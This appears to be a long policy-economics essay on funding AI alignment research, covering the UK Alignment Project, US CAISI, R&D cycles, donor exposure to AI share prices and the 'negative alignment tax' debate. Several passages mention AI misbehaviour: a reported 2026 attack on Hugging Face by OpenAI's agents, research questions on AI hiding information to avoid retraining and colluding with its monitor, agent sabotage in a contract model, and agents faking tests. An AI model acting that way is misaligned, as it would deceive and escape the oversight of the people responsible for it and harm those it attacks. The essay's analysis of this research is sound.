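Britain is the main test of whether a government will fund long-term alignment research for nearer-term reasons. On 30 July 2025, while safety was out of favour, its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for outside researchers. The fund began with just over £15 million and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing power, advice from the institute's scientists and introductions to private investors.

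The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. During the lull, the fund grew by about 80%, reaching £27 million (about $36 million) by February 2026. Its backers included the Canadian and Australian governments, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, the foundation Schmidt Sciences and several smaller charitable funds. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money. The total was still only 1% of what Fox wanted governments to raise every year.

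The UK government justified alignment research by arguing that it would increase the use of AI. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and claimed that alignment research tackles this barrier directly. The department expected greater trust to bring higher productivity, faster medical scans and new jobs. It offered no evidence of how much alignment research would increase trust, or how much more people would then use AI.

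In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute limited funding to research on reducing risks from misaligned systems. Applicants had to work either on stopping AI systems from endangering collective security even when the systems try to, or on designing systems that don't try. In one of its research agendas, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the institute asked what an AI would choose to reveal if it knew that its answers might lead people to retrain it, and how to stop an AI from colluding with the system that monitors it.

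One problem on that agenda starts from a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. Suppose a company hires an agent to do a job. The company knows one honest method, which yields $100 on average and costs the agent $16 of effort, but the agent may know others. If the company pays the agent 40% of whatever the job yields, the honest method leaves the agent with 40 − 16 = $24 on average. The agent will use another method only if it also leaves them at least $24, so the job must yield at least 24 / 0.4 = $60 on average. The company keeps the other 60%, so it gets at least $36 on average whichever method the agent chooses. Carroll showed that no other contract guarantees the company more.

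The guarantee fails if the agent can do serious damage. Suppose the agent can take an effortless gamble with an even chance of gaining $250 or losing $1,000, and the company can't make it pay for a loss. The agent receives $100 if the gamble succeeds, or $50 on average, so it prefers the gamble to honest work. The company loses $425 on average. The institute invited economists to find arrangements that work even when sabotage is possible. Methods of training an AI would take the place of the contract.

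A solution might eventually make AI more trustworthy, but hospitals are not waiting for one before they buy scanners. The funded projects cover a similar range. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are studying how the rules around an AI system affect its behaviour, including what it should remember or forget. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The checker is trained to pursue as few aims of its own as possible.

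This gap between the sales argument and the research did little harm, because ministers argued for the money while scientists defined the scope and chose the projects. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said that its gift would not influence the selection and that outside teams could pursue ideas that didn't fit any one company's plans. The government was also open about the long-term purpose, warning in its announcement that increasingly powerful models could become hard to anticipate or control. A company that gives once has limited influence over a fund like this, but it would have more if the fund needed another gift.

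Justifying alignment research as a way to increase public trust in AI could backfire, because good research may show that a popular system is unsafe, or that nobody knows how to make its successors safe. People would then be right to trust AI less, and a minister who had funded the research to increase trust might see it as a failure. Governments could avoid this by promising to find out whether AI systems deserve trust, although that goal is harder to justify to a department that wants people to use them.

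### The second round

The government had promised that a second round of grants would open in summer 2026. But by August, the UK AI Security Institute had said on its *The Alignment Project* page that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The institute gave no reason, but it had no shortage of applicants, since 41 shortlisted proposals had gone unfunded in the first round.

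The institute was also losing some of the people who had run the fund. Irving decided to return to California for family reasons. He and other members of the institute's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn, to found a non-profit called Resolution. They hope to raise $100–150 million at first, about three to four times the size of the Alignment Project. Their departure may have made a second round harder to run, but the institute hasn't said so.

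Resolution's founders chose not to join an AI company. They thought safety research inside companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and feared that urgent work on current models would crowd out their own. They also wanted to be free to warn people if they found only obstacles. They think new money for alignment is already hard to spend because too few experienced researchers are available to lead new teams. If so, a fund the size of Fox's could not have spent its first year's income well, even if governments had agreed to pay.

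### After the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, 16 months after Fox predicted a wake-up moment within one to three years. His plan depended on governments producing research before such an event. The Alignment Project had made its first awards less than five months before the attack, so its researchers had little time to produce results.

Interest had begun to return before anyone could know whether those grants would work. Irving wrote in 2026 that the range of useful things governments could do had shrunk for a while and then "expanded enormously". He also noted that governments had widely taken up the institute's tests of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model.

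In the United States, attention grew much faster than funding. That autumn a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes an observer who found senators of both parties well informed about the Hugging Face attack and in favour of new laws. He also quotes polling by David Shor in which the importance of AI to voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

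CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October, but its funding stayed at $10 million a year. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that the move could let politics affect the centre's findings, while others hoped it would bring the centre more influence and funding.

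In June 2026, before the attack, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would also have funded the centre, but in return it would have overridden many state AI laws, so prominent safety groups campaigned against it. In *The Flood*, Leicht says he thinks the draft's safety gains were real but doubts that it would have passed anyway. An argument that persuades both parties can therefore still fail to secure funding if the money depends on a deal about regulation.

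Britain did spend more. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, more than four times the Alignment Project's whole budget. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the decision to growing concern about incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The money was part of a larger package, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, gives a breakdown of the part for AI security:

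| Programme | New funding |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a new laboratory | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in computer systems | £70 million |
| First phase of a national cyber defence system | £60 million |
| Total | £415 million |

A further £40 million will pay for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The government wants the institute to spend its £120 million on testing, research and technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't mention alignment in its list of security measures. The institute may spend some of the money on alignment research, but ministers haven't publicly committed it to doing so.

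The security argument probably helped the institute. It had kept its staff and expertise through the lull, so ministers had somewhere to send money when they became worried. They could also reuse an earlier justification. In February they had argued that people must trust AI before they will use it, and in October the Budget stated that AI's opportunities depend on its being "trusted and secure". The American centre also had a name chosen to please a government focused on competition, but this brought it neither more money nor stable leadership. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the argument contributed. The incidents alone might have persuaded Britain to spend more.

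The wording seems to have had more influence on where the money went. To an official who wants security, tests, better cyber defences and a team to respond to rogue agents are more obvious things to fund than research into why an agent would try to escape its limits. The institute grew in the same year that its main alignment fund failed to open a second round, so its total budget would not show the change in government support for alignment. Researchers who make the security argument can reduce the risk of alignment losing out by asking for a separate alignment budget, because a general AI security budget lets officials choose the more familiar projects.

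### How companies could capture the subsidies

Government funding for alignment gives companies a financial reason to safetywash. A developer could describe ordinary training as teaching its model to follow instructions and ask taxpayers to pay part of the cost. The definition AE Studio uses would make this easy, because its ten examples of alignment research include methods for improving mathematical reasoning and searching through possible plans. A data centre could meet its quota of "capability-friendly" research with work its customers were already paying for.

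Tax credits, which Fox mentions as an alternative to direct grants, are especially easy to exploit. Suppose a developer spends $50 million a year on preference training and adds a $10 million study of whether its model hides misbehaviour. A 20% credit on all alignment spending would give it $12 million, more than the new study costs. A 20% credit on only the increase in alignment spending would give it $2 million, but the developer could relabel $40 million of existing product work as alignment, report an increase of $50 million and collect $10 million. To prevent this, the tax authority would have to apply the new definition to the previous year's accounts too, and would need staff who can tell a study of deception from a project to make a chatbot more pleasant.

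Grants give the government more control because experts can review each proposal before the government funds it. The Alignment Project's reviewers considered relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. The three projects described in its announcement come from universities and a non-profit, while the AI companies named there contribute money. This prevents the simplest form of capture, in which a developer receives public money to improve its own product.

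An alignment fund is supporting a project at Stanford in which Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. With most optimisers, researchers can't predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach. The new one should reach solutions with known probabilities, which might let developers steer training towards aligned behaviour. The team will also test whether a change to the model's structure makes training faster and improves performance. If only this second part works, the fund will have paid for faster AI development.

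A rule against any capability gain would exclude this project and would have excluded early RLHF research. If a stated safety purpose were enough, almost any project could qualify. Funders could instead ask applicants to name the misbehaviour they hope to reduce and the result that would count as failure. For the Stanford project, faster training without better steering would be a failure, even if it might be valuable to a company. If a project produces a trained model, the funder could require a comparison at equal capability, using tests the applicant hasn't seen.

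The final payment should depend on carrying out and reporting the comparison, whatever the result. If researchers are paid only for success, they will choose problems they expect to solve and have a reason to hide failures. A theoretical project may not produce a model, so reviewers would have to judge whether its assumptions cover the dangerous case. The assumptions behind Carroll's original result do not cover it.

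Funders also need a rule for publishing results that help developers build more capable systems. Resolution plans to publish quickly and openly by default, after checking whether a result could do harm as well as good. A public fund could require that people with no financial interest in the result do the same check. It could also ask companies what they already spend on similar work and refuse to replace that money. Companies might mislead the fund, but a false statement on a grant application is easier to investigate than a vague claim that a product has become better aligned.

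## What happens to commercially justified research in an economic downturn

Supporters of justifying alignment research commercially claim that this keeps the research going when donors lose money or governments lose interest, as in the policy lull of 2025. A company that sells coding agents needs them to work in any year, so it should keep paying researchers to stop the agents from faking tests. This is true only if companies protect research when their revenue falls, or if their revenue holds up when donations and public budgets shrink.

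### Company research over the business cycle

In theory, a recession is a good time for a company to do research, because when orders are low it loses fewer sales by moving people from production to R&D. Barlevy (2005), in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, traces this idea to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Researchers also seem to be about as inventive in recessions as in booms, judging by how many patents a given amount of R&D yields.

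US companies' R&D tends to grow more slowly in recessions. Barlevy compared economic growth from 1954 to 2002 with two measures of private R&D: inflation-adjusted spending, and the number of scientists and engineers doing the work. Growth in at least one of these fell in nearly every recession. R&D can still increase when its growth falls, as when a budget grows by 2% instead of 8%. *Intrinsic Business Cycles* (2013) cites work by Wälde and Woitek that found a similar pattern in the G7 countries between 1973 and 2000. It also notes that the correlation between R&D growth and economic growth that Barlevy reported in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007) is statistically significant.

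R&D also falls during longer slumps. Barlevy (2004), in *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models*, cites a finding by Comin and Gertler that R&D follows swings in output lasting 8 to 50 years. A 25-year alignment programme might therefore face a decade of weak research budgets as well as several short recessions.

Tight credit may stop companies from doing the extra research they want to do in a recession, but it doesn't seem to be the only reason R&D growth slows. Barlevy tested this with publicly traded companies that had at least $50 million in cash or a net worth of at least $150 million. These companies should have kept up their research if credit were the only problem, but their R&D growth dipped more clearly in recessions than R&D growth in general.

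Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2008), in *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment*, found that credit mattered a great deal to smaller firms. They studied about 13,000 French firms between 1993 and 2004, with a median size of around 30 employees. They counted a firm as short of credit if it had failed to pay a supplier in the previous year, because French banks see reports of missed payments and then lend less. About 7% of firms missed a payment in any one year. The study measured

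R&D share = R&D investment / (R&D investment + physical investment)

When sales fell by 10%, firms that had paid their suppliers raised their research share by about 0.2 percentage points in the same year, or 4% of its average level. Firms that had missed a payment reduced it by about 0.25 points, or 5%. The firms that had missed a payment didn't raise the share by a similar amount when their sales grew strongly, so a downturn could permanently reduce their research.

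A firm's R&D share can rise while its R&D spending falls. If a firm cuts its total investment from €100 million to €90 million after a bad year and raises the R&D share from 5% to 5.2%, its R&D spending falls from €5 million to €4.68 million. The firms without credit problems may also have been less committed to research than they appeared. When Aghion and colleagues allowed for the possibility that sales and investment affect each other, the rise in these firms' R&D share was no longer statistically significant, but the effect of missed payments remained. In the version published four years later, *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment*, Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2012) concluded that R&D investment rises in downturns if a firm can borrow freely and falls if it can't.

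The French and American results conflict for firms with plenty of money. This may be partly because Barlevy looked at the R&D growth of large companies during national recessions, while Aghion and colleagues looked at how mostly small firms divided their investment when their own sales fell. Both sets of results suggest that research is at risk when a company runs short of money.

The French effect appeared only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or own few physical assets. AI developers certainly rely on outside finance. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It had also committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12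 months. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could get through a bad year without cutting its research. A smaller developer with similar obligations and no such reserve would have to cut research, because it can't easily get out of a data-centre contract but can cancel an experiment within a day. The French figures may exaggerate the danger to researchers' jobs, because they leave out much of researchers' pay, which is steadier than other R&D costs. But alignment teams also need computing power, which a company can take away without dismissing anyone.

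### Which research companies cut first

If even rich companies reduce R&D growth in recessions, they must have some reason other than tight credit. Barlevy suggests that they expect rivals to learn from any new idea and soon compete away the profit. A company then cares mostly about what the idea will earn in its first year or two, and a recession lowers those earnings.

Suppose a training method that makes agents more honest costs $8 million to develop, and rivals copy it after a year. In a normal year the company would earn an extra $10 million from its lead, so it would develop the method. In a recession it would earn only $6 million, so it would wait. If rivals needed five years to copy the method, a one-year recession would reduce the total gain from $50 million to $46 million, and the company would still develop it.

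Sedgley, Burger and Tan cite supporting evidence from Fabrizio and Tsolmon (2014), who found that R&D follows the business cycle more closely in industries where products go out of date quickly and patents offer weak protection. AI is probably such an industry, since developers replace their models within months and safety researchers often publish their methods. In a recession, a company therefore has the most reason to postpone the alignment research that other companies can most easily adopt.

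Companies do more of some things in recessions, such as retraining workers and upgrading to machines already on the market. Rivals learn nothing from these, so the company keeps the whole benefit. By analogy, an AI developer short of money might still add hidden tests to a coding agent's training, but put off looking for a method that would work on tasks nobody can check. None of these studies looked at alignment teams, so this is only a guess.

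The technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023, when interest rates rose and share prices fell, give some indication of what happens to such research in a downturn. In November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dismissed about half its employees, including nearly everyone on a team that studied whether its algorithms treated people unfairly. In early 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts, Microsoft disbanded its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had already shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to about seven. Microsoft kept a separate office that set company-wide rules for AI, and it was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI at the time.

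The cuts are only rough evidence about alignment research, because both teams worked mainly on fairness and other social effects, and the downturn wasn't the only reason for the cuts. Twitter had a new owner with different views and heavy debts, and Microsoft was in a hurry to put OpenAI's models into its products. Still, Microsoft cut its team even though the team worked directly with product designers. Finding faults before a release may improve a product but can also delay it, and managers under pressure may notice the delay more than the improvement.

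### New names after the AI winters

Funding for AI has collapsed twice, in periods called AI winters. The first came in the 1970s. The British government cut support for most university AI research after a critical review by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and American military funders began to demand more practical results. The second began in the late 1980s, after a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists to jobs such as checking computer orders.

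Many researchers continued their work under other names, such as machine learning, informatics, knowledge-based systems and computational intelligence. This supports part of the claim, because people with a useful product could still sell it to buyers who had lost faith in AI. Someone working on speech recognition, for example, could sell it without mentioning intelligence.

The new names suited narrow problems better than broad ones. A researcher who wanted to understand intelligence in general had less to offer customers and more reason to change subjects. Alignment research could divide in the same way. Work on test-faking could continue as software quality work, but a study of whether models conceal their aims would be hard to describe as something a customer had asked for.

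The second winter is also evidence against the claim, because the boom before it was commercial. Companies were buying expert systems and expensive computers designed to run them. But the programs were costly to update and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. Cheaper general-purpose computers caught up with the specialized machines, and the market for those machines collapsed in 1987. The US military cut its spending on AI around the same time. Researchers had used sales to show that their field was worth funding, so they lost credibility as well as customers when the sales stopped.

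### What the failure of FTX cost

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had opened that February and by September had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably not be able to pay many of the grants it had promised. Some groups that had already received money set it aside or gave it back, in case the bankruptcy lawyers demanded it.

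Alignment researchers lost a major donor within days, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work or the demand for AI. A research group that also had paying customers would have kept some of its income.

FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic earlier in 2022. Anthropic kept the money because it had already received it and had given FTX shares in return, which the people winding up FTX later sold to other investors. Anthropic had very little revenue at the time, so income from customers can't explain its survival. A non-profit can get part of this protection by asking donors to pay several years of a grant upfront, though a bankrupt donor's creditors might still try to recover the gift.

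### How far today's funders depend on AI share prices

Cryptocurrency wealth funded a good deal of alignment research in 2022, and AI companies' shares now have a similar role. Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, warned that many donors' wealth rises and falls with AI shares. The foundation Good Ventures appeared to have old investments in Meta, and other donors had stakes in Anthropic. Todd used option prices to estimate that shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had about a 15% chance of losing more than half their value within a year. Other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably fall at the same time, so donors' capital might halve.

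Much depends on a few of these donors. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work in 2026. It also advises dozens of other AI safety funders. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. Donors who own different assets might still cut the same project if they take advice from the same people.

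The next large source of donations would be even more exposed to a downturn. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI wealth will soon add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The projection covers giving to every cause, so AI safety would get only part of the money. It also assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI complete an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange.

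Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion, and sales of extra shares later brought the total to $93.5 billion. The company priced its shares at $83, and they first traded at $111.50. By 24 November they had closed at $81.91, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) describes a wider fall in technology shares, in which Nvidia had its worst week since 2008.

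The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading, but most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, until about the middle of May 2027, and the founders up to a year. If an employee planned to give away shares worth $10 million at the first trade, those shares were worth about $7.3 million three trading days later. The amount a charity receives will depend on the share price in 2027.

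OpenAI has not yet gone public. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) gives safety as the company's reason for waiting, and Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reports that markets were not the cause. By December, though, weak investor interest had also become a problem. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI sought $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped. By December, it wanted to raise no more than $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

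Donors could reduce their exposure by selling their AI shares. Greg Colbourn, a commenter on Todd's essay, thought they should sell anyway because the shares give them a personal reason to oppose a pause in AI development. Todd shared some of this concern, but he expects AI shares to do about ten times as well as the market as a whole if AI transforms the economy, so donors who sell would have far less to spend in the situation they are preparing for. He also doubted that selling would do much to protect research budgets, because donors' other investments would probably fall in the same crash.

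Customer revenue depends less on share prices than investment does. When investors were losing confidence in AI companies in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had just reported revenue 47% above the previous quarter. Research that pays for itself through sales could continue through a crash in which only investors lose money. But AI developers spend both investors' and customers' money, so their safety teams depend on both. If the crash began with a general recession, some customers might also switch to cheaper models or stop paying. Others might buy more AI agents to save on staff, but agents are too new for anyone to know which response would be more common.

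### How much protection several funders give

Suppose a research programme gets equal amounts from n funders. Each contribution varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, measured as a percentage of the contribution. The correlation r between any two contributions is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

Each funder supplies 1/n of the budget, so its own variation adds σ²/n² to the variance of the whole. There are n of these terms. There are also n(n − 1) ordered pairs of funders, and each pair adds rσ²/n². The total is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and its square root is the standard deviation of the programme's income:

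combined risk = σ√((1 + (n − 1)r)/n)

With four independent funders, the combined risk is 0.5σ, half the risk of relying on one. If the correlation between funders is r = 0.8, the combined risk is 0.92σ, so the programme is only slightly more secure than with one funder but has four sets of grant reports to write. If σ is 40% and the annual budget is $10 million, the standard deviation of the programme's income is $2 million with independent funders and about $3.7 million with correlated ones.

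Adding more funders of the same kind would barely help, because at r = 0.8 the combined risk can never fall below 0.89σ, however many there are. Replacing one of the four with a funder whose contributions are unrelated to the other three's would help more, reducing the risk to 0.74σ. A government worried about rogue agents might be such a funder, since it would still need protection from them after share prices fell. A business that sells monitoring tools might be another, as long as its customers aren't mostly AI companies.

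Unequal contributions also weaken the protection. If one funder supplies 70% of the money and three others supply 10% each, the combined risk is 0.72σ even when all four are independent. A field in which one foundation directs about $1 billion a year is closer to this case.

Correlation also changes the earlier estimate that a second, unrelated funder raises a 25-year programme's chance of surviving four recessions from 41% to 85%. If each funder again has a 20% chance of withdrawing in a recession, but their withdrawals have a correlation of 0.8, the chance that both withdraw in the same recession is

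0.2² + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16.8%

instead of 4%. The programme then has about a 48% chance (0.832⁴) of surviving all four, so the second funder adds only 7 percentage points where it had seemed to add 44.

Nobody knows r, the correlation between alignment funders. It also changes, because sources of money that seem unrelated in ordinary years often fall together in a crisis. A programme that estimates r from a few good years will probably underestimate its risk.

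### Laboratories that investors fund without products

Some private investors fund research without asking for a product. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports figures from The Economist on 29 research laboratories founded over two years, many by well-known researchers who had left large technology companies. The laboratories raised $23 billion in total, though fewer than 35% of them (at most ten) had released anything commercial.

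The best known of these companies is Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It has raised a reported $8 billion and says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, a system that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, raised $2 billion and does sell a tool for adapting AI models.

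These laboratories weaken the argument that researchers must promise near-term product value to get private money, since investors will evidently wait for years if the possible reward is large enough. A laboratory that has raised $1 billion and spends $200 million a year can work for five years without raising more, which is longer than most grants last.

Investors in these laboratories still expect to make money, but they are betting on a very large return instead of an early one. That return is far more likely to come from a powerful AI system than from a proof that a particular way of building one is unsafe. Few of the 29 laboratories put safety at the centre of their plans, so the $23 billion does not measure what investors would pay for alignment research. Even Safe Superintelligence intends to advance capability, while keeping safety ahead of it.

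These laboratories, which have no customers, may also be the first to close in a long crash. A company with customers can cut costs and live on its sales, but these laboratories must persuade investors again when their cash runs out. Todd expected start-ups without revenue to have trouble raising money after a crash, and some to fail. Investors also often pay in stages, so a laboratory may not have all the money it has announced. The cash can protect research while it lasts, and a crash that ends before it runs out would do the laboratory little harm.

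### Whether a crash would reduce the need for the research

A crash that cut safety budgets would also leave AI companies with less money to build dangerous systems, which Todd calls a "saving grace". He thought that a 50% fall in AI share prices might lengthen his estimate of the time to transformative AI by a couple of years. Because of this link, some donors hold AI shares so that they will have more to give if AI advances quickly, accepting that they will have less if it slows down. This strategy is known as mission hedging.

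Whether a delay in transformative AI makes up for cuts to alignment research depends on how long the cuts last. Suppose donors and companies spend $1 billion a year on alignment research and transformative AI is five years away, so they would spend $5 billion before it arrives. A crash then halves the budget and delays transformative AI by two years. If the budget never recovers, they would spend $0.5 billion a year for seven years, for a total of $3.5 billion, which is less than they would have spent without the crash. If it recovers after two years, they would spend $0.5 billion a year for two years and $1 billion a year for five, for a total of $6 billion, which is more.

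If a downturn permanently halves annual research funding, a delay in transformative AI makes up for the loss only if it is as long as the time originally left. Two extra years would be enough if transformative AI were two years away. If it were 20 years away, the same delay would still leave total funding at $11 billion instead of $20 billion. People who expect transformative AI soon therefore have some reason to welcome a crash, while those who expect it later have more reason to worry about research funding.

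A crash would affect more than funding. Experienced researchers might leave the field during the downturn and not come back. But computing power would become cheaper as companies cancelled training runs, and academics could afford larger experiments. Cheaper computing could also help people trying new ways to build more capable systems, especially if they no longer had to work on their employers' existing products. The crash might therefore delay such systems less than the fall in investment suggests.

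A crash could make AI laws harder or easier to pass. Todd feared that people who had warned about AI would look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and that new laws would be harder to pass for some years. Some campaigners hope instead that AI companies would lose political influence along with their money, and that artists, workers and others with complaints about AI could then win strict rules. Todd became more careful not to exaggerate what AI will do in the near term, because people might otherwise think that the case for safety depends on it. Researchers who justify alignment by the growth of the AI market make their case depend even more on that market, and would need another reason ready if it crashed.

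## The claim that alignment research raises capability, and the risk in it

A company short of money is most likely to keep paying for alignment research that also makes its models better at their work. AE Studio argues that researchers should look for alignment methods that do this, because developers would adopt them even if they didn't care about safety. But a method that makes models more capable may also lead to dangerous systems sooner, so a researcher who uses this argument has to ask whether the progress in alignment is worth having less time before those systems arrive.

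### The 2024 case for a negative alignment tax

Alignment researchers had usually treated an alignment tax of zero as the best possible result. In 2024 AE Studio proposed aiming for a negative tax, in which alignment makes systems more capable. It argued that companies will keep building more powerful systems, whatever safety researchers advise, because they expect to earn enormous sums from AI. If the safest method also performs best, the argument goes, even a company that cares only about profit will have to adopt it to keep up with its rivals, whereas it would have no reason to switch to a method with a tax of zero.

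AE Studio distinguished such methods from techniques that developers can use for either purpose. For example, a developer can have an agent think through the consequences of an action before taking it, and tell it to consider the ethics, the cost or both. Considering both takes slightly longer than considering only the cost, so there is still a small alignment tax. AE Studio wanted methods that inherently improve both performance and alignment.

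AE Studio's main example was RLHF, which the leading developers had all adopted to some degree. But a developer can use RLHF to train for helpfulness alone, and one critic expected a model to be more capable if harmlessness were left out. AE Studio also cited OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves its problem-solving and its resistance to jailbreaks. A reader pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said whether it trained o1 that way. AE Studio was most excited about systems that treat others' interests as part of their own goals, but it had no example of one.

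It also drew encouragement from its own survey of about 125 alignment researchers, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). Respondents generally disagreed both that advancing capability and doing alignment research are "mutually exclusive goals" and that nobody should do alignment research with "some probability" of advancing capability. They also overestimated how much their colleagues would agree with such statements.

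Both statements are so extreme that disagreeing with them reveals little. "Some probability" includes one chance in a million, and "mutually exclusive" means nobody could ever do both. A researcher who thinks many alignment projects do more harm than good could still reject both statements. In *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer report on the same survey, AE Studio concluded that researchers expect their work to add little to capability because capability is already advancing so fast. But the two statements don't mention speed, and roughly two-thirds of the same researchers supported pausing or slowing AI development. Nearly all the researchers volunteered after reading posts on two online forums, and people who do alignment research for a living have a reason to believe it is harmless.

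### What AE Studio's examples measured

Some of the ten papers that AE Studio listed in 2025 have little to do with alignment. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes many candidate plans, then combines and revises the best ones. The paper measures how often the model produces a trip or schedule that meets every requirement. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that models trained to criticise flawed answers solved more mathematics problems than models trained to copy correct ones. Both methods make a model more useful, but neither paper tests whether a model is trying to do what people intend.

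*Aligner* (2024) is closer to the subject. It trains a small model to rewrite a larger model's answers, then measures whether the new versions are more helpful and less harmful. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) starts from the finding that RLHF makes models lose some of their earlier abilities. It recovers part of the loss by averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF. This is useful, but it reduces a positive alignment tax and isn't an example of a negative one.

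### Why a method can have a negative tax and still leave danger cheaper

Some of the disagreement arose because people used "alignment tax" to mean different things. AE Studio mostly meant the effect of alignment work on how useful AI is. A critic was more concerned with how much harder it is to build a safe transformative system than a dangerous one, and pointed out that alignment work can make AI more useful without closing that gap.

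Suppose a dangerous system would cost $10 billion to build and a safe one $15 billion. Researchers then discover an alignment method that saves $2 billion on either system by making training more efficient. Every developer adopts it, so the alignment tax is negative by AE Studio's measure. But a dangerous system now costs $8 billion and a safe one $13 billion. The dangerous system is still $5 billion cheaper, and more companies can afford to build it. The safe system would become the cheaper choice only if the method saved over $5 billion more on it than on the dangerous one.

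Another critic argued that the tax should include what the company could have earned by spending the money elsewhere. If $10 million of alignment research brings in $12 million of extra sales, the company gains $2 million. But if spending the same $10 million on better training data would have brought in $20 million, choosing alignment costs the company $8 million. A company under competitive pressure will compare the two investments, because its rivals are free to buy the data.

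AE Studio accepted that making AI more useful through alignment research doesn't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. But it replied that some alignment methods might be the most efficient way to improve certain capabilities, and that researchers should look for those. Such a method would satisfy both critics if it also didn't help anyone build a dangerous system. RLHF doesn't meet that condition, because a developer can use it to train a model for almost any behaviour that a rater can recognise.

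### How alignment results speed up AI

The simplest form of capability spillover is reuse. Once researchers publish a training method, any developer can apply it, as nearly all of them did with preference training.

A discovery about how models work can also help people design better ones, which is the usual worry about interpretability.

Alignment research can also remove an obstacle to releasing a system. A company couldn't sell a cleaning robot that occasionally injures children until researchers fixed the fault. Removing the obstacle can increase danger even when the research makes the system safer. Suppose a company will release a system if it estimates the chance of catastrophe is below 1%, though society would accept only 0.01%. If research reduces the chance from 5% to 0.5%, the company will release a system it would otherwise have kept off the market, and everyone will face a 0.5%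 chance of catastrophe.

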